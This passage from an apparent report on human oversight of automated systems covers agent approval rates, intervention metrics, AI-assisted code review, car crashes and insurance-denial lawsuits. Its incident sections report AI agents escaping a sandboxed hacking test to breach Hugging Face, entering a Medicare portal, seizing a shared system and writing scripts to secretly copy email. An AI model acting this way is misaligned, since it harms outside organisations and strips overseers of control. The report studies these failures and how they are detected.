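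Anthropic also published a much more informative test, which used planted errors. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes how 1,053 paid developers worked with the agent without knowing what the test was for. Partway through each session, the organisers swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. The sample is large enough to put the true rate between about 12% and 16%. Each developer saw only one dangerous command, which is closer to real work than the experiments in which half the advice was wrong.

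Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, reports that users refused roughly 17% of requests early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. People may pay more attention to one large decision than to fifty small ones, although users can reject a plan out of preference as well as because of an error.

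Anthropic used the test to justify a new default. Since 14 August, new sessions on most plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check decides which actions to block. This check would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The comparison doesn't show how often either the check or a person would stop a safe command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

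If the test results hold up, auto mode makes Claude Code safer by blocking dangerous commands more often, but it gives people less control over each action. An organisation that adopts it can no longer claim that a person approves each command.

### Interruptions

Anthropic's February study measured how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn typically lasts about 45 seconds and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by monitoring it and stepping in when needed.

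That is plausible, but interruptions are an imprecise measure of monitoring. Users who approve each action can object by refusing, so an interruption may only take the place of a refusal. Anthropic also found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

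The study also covered nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Privacy limits prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data directly, and no outside audit of the figures appears to be public.

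Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require them to approve every action. The test with dangerous commands supports its case against mandatory approval. To show that supervision works better, the company would need to know what share of an agent's wrong actions supervisors stop in time, which a count of interruptions does not measure.

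### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successful research tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. An AI classifier produced the figure from six months of OpenAI's own records, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also relied on its own metrics when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern".

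The figure is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's researchers take an active part in long tasks. But an intervention could be anything from correcting a serious error to changing the question, and the figure excludes failed tasks, in which a supervisor may have missed something important. It also does not show whether anyone was watching the successful tasks that ran without intervention.

A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer errors or because they were paying less attention.

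### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed independent evidence on whether human review keeps up with AI-written code. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

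| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so pull requests per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

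These figures do not prove that reviewers became careless, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. When He and colleagues compared AI-authored changes with others by the same developer in the same month, they found that people were about as likely to review the AI-authored ones and wrote about 9% more comments on them. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reversals misses defects that nobody has found. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The data are confidential, so other researchers cannot recheck them, and a company this enthusiastic about AI may not be typical.

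*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public code from 224 organisations, found that the share of changes with a formal human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower among those with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removed the difference. People running many agents had far less of their work reviewed, less than 30% by the end of the study period. But only about half of their changes were reviewed even in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents cannot explain the whole difference.

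*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than changes made by humans. Both findings can be true if a minority of changes attract long discussions.

### How long companies took to notice

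Approval and review figures mostly cover agents doing roughly what their users asked. When an agent does something unauthorised, a company's control over it depends heavily on how long the people responsible take to notice (the time to detection). All dates below are in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | Who noticed first | When those affected heard from the company | When it became public |
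|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Suspicious activity on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent and the Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of old records | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
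| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old records | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models, running as agents, got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack when OpenAI's staff made contact. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. Three days later, it discovered that its agents might be responsible. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the date when Hugging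 Face cut off access.

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI recorded the incident internally within 54 days, but took another 29 days to email the agency that runs Medicare. The agency took the portal offline five days later. Business Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public.

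At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and that its response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Anthropic started looking for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company found all three incidents within a day of starting its review. The earliest had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, and neither of the two organisations the company could reach had detected anything.

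In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, the companies already had the evidence in their logs, but nobody had recognised it. Investigators later used the logs to reconstruct what happened, which is what the record condition requires, but having the logs did not give anyone control at the time. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search its records for such incidents.

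These three cases probably make detection look slower than it usually is, because an agent that staff stop within seconds rarely makes the news. But there may also be incidents that nobody has found.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's technical report says that around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared system and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing something similar. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the shared system failed in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company closed some of the gaps and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

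The time to detection therefore depends on what counts as detection. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack that began on 11 July, but it stopped the tests 23 days after the June alert and 55 days after the first sighting. The on-call staff faced a difficult judgment, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. But OpenAI's leaders also lacked information, since those responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were. The company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

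Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June.

### Stopping agents after the fact

OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that people did stop the agents. OpenAI ended the hacking test on 20 July and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that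 OpenAI had shelved the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

The halts and training pauses are good evidence that people have the authority to stop these systems and that their orders take effect. But they came after agents had entered other organisations' systems, so they show that the companies regained control after losing it. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of control, because staff acted on a problem before the public had the model.

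Pausing one model does not necessarily slow a company's work either. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. The restriction still achieved its purpose of reducing work on the model that worried OpenAI most.

OpenAI disclosed six new incidents in September, when it also introduced a new internal reporting process, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that it disclosed four more in October, including two it rated "critical" that had taken months to discover or disclose. On 18 November it disclosed one only a few weeks old, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised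 recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This disclosure was faster than those of the two critical incidents, but one case does not establish a trend.

Two days earlier, California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents. The state alleges that the company did not catch the Hugging Face attack and ignored earlier warnings, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the allegations and says that the problem affects the whole industry and that it has added safeguards.

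OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. One of them, METR, will assess OpenAI's monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's assessment could provide an independent check on how quickly the company notices problems. But Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI can withhold some material, and that Apollo Research, another of the four, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

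### Tests and ordinary use

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because in both cases the companies had told the models to break into something and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. Even so, Anthropic found unauthorised access in only 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. According to OpenAI's own later measurement, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure.

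The Medicare incident is harder to dismiss as a product of hacking tests, because the agent was supposed to be looking up health statistics. But the agent also lacked the usual safeguards, and a single case can't show how often such incidents happen.

A company could measure how well people supervise agents in ordinary work by planting harmless but unauthorised actions in a random sample of sessions and recording how many the supervisors notice and how long they take. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was similar, but covered only people who approve each step.

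## Automated vehicles: driving data and crash trials

Modern cars can record what the software and the driver were doing from moment to moment. After a crash, investigators can compare a claim that a person was in control with the record of the last few seconds. They cannot do this for military strikes when the logs are missing or secret. Crash investigators made this comparison after two deaths, in Florida and Arizona, where a person was supposed to be supervising the car.

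### Who is supposed to drive

With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. SAE, the engineering society that defines levels of driving automation, classes Autopilot as Level 2. A Level 2 driver must keep their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and must brake, accelerate and steer as if the system were off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Companies testing more automated cars have often paid a safety driver to supervise the car and be ready to take over.

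A driverless service such as Waymo's has nobody at the wheel, but a car that cannot determine how to proceed can request guidance from remote staff. Waymo says the software drives and people only advise, a position summed up in the title of its *Advice, not control* (2026). Armed forces and insurers claim the opposite. To check Waymo's claim, outsiders would still need to know how often people step in and what changes when they do.

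### Takeover time and attention

Takeover time is the time between an alert and the driver regaining control. At 62 mph, the speed in the Florida crash, a car covers about 91 feet every second, so small differences in takeover time matter. But a driver using driver assistance also has to notice hazards that trigger no alert. In the Arizona crash, the safety driver reacted quickly, steering about a second after she looked up, but it was too late because she had been looking down as the car approached the pedestrian. A driver can also grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead, so a short takeover time doesn't prove that the driver understood the situation.

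Carmakers monitor drivers' attention by sensing hands on the wheel or by pointing a camera at the driver. In a motion filed after the Florida trial, Tesla (2025) said only four cars used driver-facing cameras for this in 2019. Sensing hands on the wheel can miss distraction. According to Tesla's own data, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel continuously for at least 20 seconds before the crash, although he was feeling around for a dropped phone. A camera could have recorded that he was looking down, but it cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

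### Disengagements and requests for help

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. California has required companies testing automated cars to report these events and the miles driven. A company can lower its disengagement rate by testing on easy roads or telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene. A low rate may also mean that drivers are not paying attention, as may a low rate of interventions in the work of AI agents. The Arizona test car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it approached the pedestrian, and a disengagement count up to then would have shown no problems.

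For driverless services, the nearest equivalent is how often remote staff help. Seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to give US Senator Edward J. Markey this figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Waymo, however, has disclosed that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. That staffing provides 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1 minute and 46 seconds per ride. Even if the cars averaged 30 mph, they would be moving for more than 11 hours for every hour of staff time. Remote staff therefore cannot be driving most of the cars or watching each one continuously, which is good evidence for Waymo's claim that the software does the driving. The figures do not show how often the cars need help or how good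 the help is.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had never used remote driving on public roads. Some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but they have done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla said its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

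Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, with an average one-way connection delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found no established limit for remote advice. These delays don't include the time a person needs to look at the scene and decide, which is probably much longer.

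All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. In that case the assistant affected the outcome, and the software failed to catch the mistake.

Even a complete count of requests would miss errors that the software makes without registering any uncertainty, because those errors don't trigger a request. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Answering it would require records of the requests, the staff's answers, and the mistakes the car made without requesting help.

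### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, which argued that McGee was entirely to blame because a driver must stay in control whether or not Autopilot is on.

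Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. Pressing the accelerator stopped the cruise control from braking, but the car continued to steer. The table combines the court's summary of the evidence with the distances shown in a video made from the car's data. The times marked "about" assume a steady 62 mph.

| Time before impact | What happened |
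|---|---|
| 66 seconds | The car displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake |
| At least 20 seconds | The car began detecting McGee's hands on the wheel without a break |
| About 11 seconds | McGee was 1,000 feet away and could have seen the junction if he had looked |
| About 1.9 seconds | The video shows the car detecting a vehicle 170 feet ahead |
| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot switched itself off and displayed an alert |
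| About 1.3 seconds | The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian 116 feet ahead |

The car also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road, but it did not sound an alarm or apply the emergency brakes. Tesla counts one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds, but according to the court's summary, none came between the warning at 66 seconds and the alert just before impact.

The timing favours Tesla in some respects. An attentive driver would have had ample time to stop, whereas a warning when the car detected the Tahoe would have given McGee less than two seconds to react. McGee's longer record with Autopilot is worse for the company. In the three months he owned the car, it locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times, each known as a "strikeout". He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the fatal trip, he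 had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

### How the data came back

The most detailed record, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot, was nearly lost. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded it to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company probably deleted the copy in its central database. When a police investigator took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre two months later, a technician told him the data was corrupted.

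The police kept the computer, and in October 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot within minutes in a forensic copy, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that it had the data after all. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything, and said the snapshot helped its case by showing that McGee had time to react. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

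### The experts' arguments

The plaintiffs relied mainly on Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, and Mary Cummings, a safety expert. They argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. Cummings testified that Tesla did this to increase sales, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Autopilot Misuse Went Unchecked by Tesla, Expert Claims*.

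Tesla answered that only one car in 2019, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, restricted its system to mapped roads. It said it had tested that year's best-rated cars and found none that could have avoided the crash. The software that detected the Tahoe was collecting data for future features and was not connected to the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane could also have caused accidents, because cars would sometimes stop for hazards that did not exist.

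Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, so a different design might not have saved Benavides Leon. But the concession does not rebut the narrower charge that Tesla relied on McGee to supervise Autopilot after collecting evidence that he often failed to do so.

### The duty that drivers accept

Carmakers have a serious argument that a driver who turns on driver assistance has agreed to supervise it. Before first using Autosteer, McGee had to enable it while parked and acknowledge its limits. Every time he turned it on, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. He testified that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. Unlike an overloaded caseworker, he could see everything he needed, had time to act and could override the system at any moment. Tesla adds that holding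 carmakers liable for a driver's recklessness would discourage safety features that help more careful drivers.

This argument had worked before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Florida case was the first in which the victim was outside the car. Benavides Leon had not accepted any warnings, so McGee's agreement with Tesla could hardly determine what he or the company owed her.

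A driver who accepts the duty to supervise a car can still misunderstand what it will do. McGee also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom cited this expectation when she ruled that his admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible.

The makers have a strong argument about who should have been supervising the car. The acceptance screen, like an approval log, is weak evidence that anyone was. For about 11 seconds, McGee could have controlled the car but did not, so "the driver was in control" is true only in the sense that he had the authority to act.

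### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million ($19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo), according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

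The 33% is the jury's judgment of responsibility for the harm, not a measure of how much of the driving Tesla's software did. The jury heard several theories of what Tesla did wrong, and the percentage does not show which of them persuaded it. The punitive damages are even less informative. According to Tesla's motion, Cummings told the press that the jury had linked them to a cover-up of data, although Bloom had ruled the data dispute irrelevant to punitive damages.

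Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups back Tesla, arguing that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), and no decision appears to be public.

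### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez was supervising from the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera facing Vasquez.

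NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system registered a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

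Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the safety driver instead. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

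Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that the NTSB should not have put Vasquez first. The car had completed the test route 72 times without incident, and he argues that this was bound to make a supervisor less vigilant. He is right that Uber should have expected this, and the NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But Vasquez had placed her phone by the console at the start of the trip and was distracted throughout, so fading vigilance may not be the whole explanation.

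Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial that could have examined Uber's share of the responsibility.

### What made the claims testable

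Both investigations depended on surviving logs. From McGee's account alone, a jury would have known that he looked down, but not what the car had detected. His testimony about what he expected from Autopilot also mattered because, as in the Delft simulator study, recorded behaviour could not show what a driver understood.

In the Florida trial, experts on both sides could challenge each other's interpretation of the same data. Tesla had to explain why the car detected people and did not brake, and the plaintiffs' experts had to admit what they could not prove about McGee's phone. The jury could then divide the fault between the driver and Tesla instead of assigning it all to one of them. The Tempe case had good logs and an independent investigation by the NTSB, but the NTSB does not assign liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

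Few claims receive this much scrutiny. Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial, and this one reached a jury only after the plaintiffs turned down a confidential settlement. Crashes also reveal little about how drivers usually supervise the car, because nobody goes through the logs of the many trips on which a driver looks away and nothing happens. A carmaker could examine a random sample of trips to estimate how often drivers are watching the road. Even crash data may become harder for outsiders to get. The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access and that he could not extract the same data after a crash today.

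## Court challenges over insurance, work and policing decisions

In the Florida crash case, the car's data helped a jury divide the blame between a driver and Tesla. Most disputes about who made a decision start with less evidence, such as a letter ending a nursing-home stay or a message blocking a driver from an app. Courts examine whether a person made the decision only when a rule makes that relevant, such as a contract that promises review by a doctor, a law that gives people rights against automated decisions, or a public body's duty to check its tools for discrimination.

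News reports are often unclear about how much a court has established. An American judge deciding whether a complaint states a valid claim assumes that its factual allegations are true, so letting the case continue does not confirm them. Neither of the large insurance cases below appears to have produced a finding on whether doctors or software made the disputed denials.

### What UnitedHealth promised

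Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The tool compares a patient with about six million others to forecast how many days of care the patient will need.

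According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, the first major ruling came on 13 February 2025. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides the state laws behind them. He kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith because they depended on the company's documents. UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court can compare that statement with what the company did without applying any state rule on Medicare coverage.

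UnitedHealth may therefore have sold its customers a promise that a person would decide whether to cover their care. If software made the decisions, the company may have broken that promise even where the denials were medically sound. A doctor who read the whole file and wrongly refused care would not have broken it.

UnitedHealth says the idea that nH Predict makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise". In August 2025 it asked the court to first establish whether the company had used the tool in place of medical directors in the named patients' cases. This could have ended the lawsuit cheaply if the records supported the company. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused the request (*Order*, 2025), and later explained that the factual and legal issues were too closely connected to separate.

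### What UnitedHealth had to produce

The two sides then disagreed about which documents the patients could see. The patients had to show that a request was relevant, and UnitedHealth had to show that anything it withheld was irrelevant or too burdensome to produce. On 9 March 2026, Elkins issued the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which granted much of what the patients wanted.

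| Material UnitedHealth had to produce | What it could help to show |
|---|---|
| Policies and training on nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Whether practice changed after July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict |
| Documents on the tool's design, goals and use | Whether the company meant it to replace doctors' judgment |
| Documents on buying naviHealth to handle this kind of care, and on projected savings | Whether the company expected the tool to reduce care |
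| Performance, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Whether staff could depart from a forecast without a penalty |
| Documents from the company's AI Review Board, and its members' names | Whether anyone checked how the tool performed |
| Documents on government investigations of AI in these claims | What regulators had asked, and whether practice changed afterwards |

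Elkins also ruled that UnitedHealth could not limit the staff it named to those who had handled the named patients' cases. But she let it withhold the tool's source code, rules and underlying data. That fits a contract claim about who made the decisions, but without this material the patients' experts may find it harder to work out which forecasts were wrong and how many errors a careful doctor should have caught.

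The employment records may be the most useful. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents showed that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could have exceeded the forecast for some patients and gone under it for others, but they could not often have allowed more time than the tool forecast and still met the target. Such a target would be strong evidence that staff disagreement with the tool had little effect on how long patients stayed, even if a medical director signed every denial.

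None of the disputed requests was specifically for logs of how long directors spent on each file or how often they rejected a forecast, though the documents on the tool's use may include such figures. The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase suggests that the new process changed decisions, but doctors applying a stricter policy could also have caused it.

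### The "90% error rate"

The most widely repeated figure about nH Predict, that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, is an allegation by the patients. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, this would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have rechecked the other 99,800, so on these figures alone the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

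The 90% figure should not be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some may win because they supply new records. It also isn't an error rate for the software. UnitedHealth says a medical director decided each of these cases, so frequent reversals would be evidence of poor decisions by its doctors as much as of poor forecasts.

### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

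A judge moved UnitedHealth's deadline for producing the documents from 30 March to 29 April 2026. Its lawyers blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

A defence raised by UnitedHealth could, if it succeeds, limit what the patients recover without any finding about the doctors' role in the decisions. The patients argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members paid too much for insurance that lacked the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients objected that it had raised this defence far too late, but Elkins allowed it on 1 September 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District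 of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Patrick Rucker and colleagues reported on another insurer, Cigna, for the news organisation ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). They found that its doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Together, the doctors spent about 100 hours on these denials, or little more than two hours per working day.

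Cigna's doctors used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks the code for a test or treatment against the diagnosis codes for which the insurer covers it. Patients sued in July 2023, alleging that doctors signed off the mismatches in batches without opening patients' files.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna responds that PxDx speeds up approvals and sends claims that fail the policy's criteria to medical directors, who review the codes, the policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure "inaccurate" and says that directors can and do reverse denials on appeal. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx on some claims from two of the patients, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, and then denying certain services.

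Cigna's position is more reasonable than an average of 1.2 seconds per claim makes it sound. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, the doctor may have little to judge. The medical judgment was made when the policy was written, so that may be where humans exercised control. But a doctor who sees only codes cannot notice that a clinic entered the wrong one, or that something in the patient's history justifies the test. Sign-off times would help settle how long the doctors took, though even an average ten times as long would be only 12 seconds per claim.

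### The ruling on "pushing the button"

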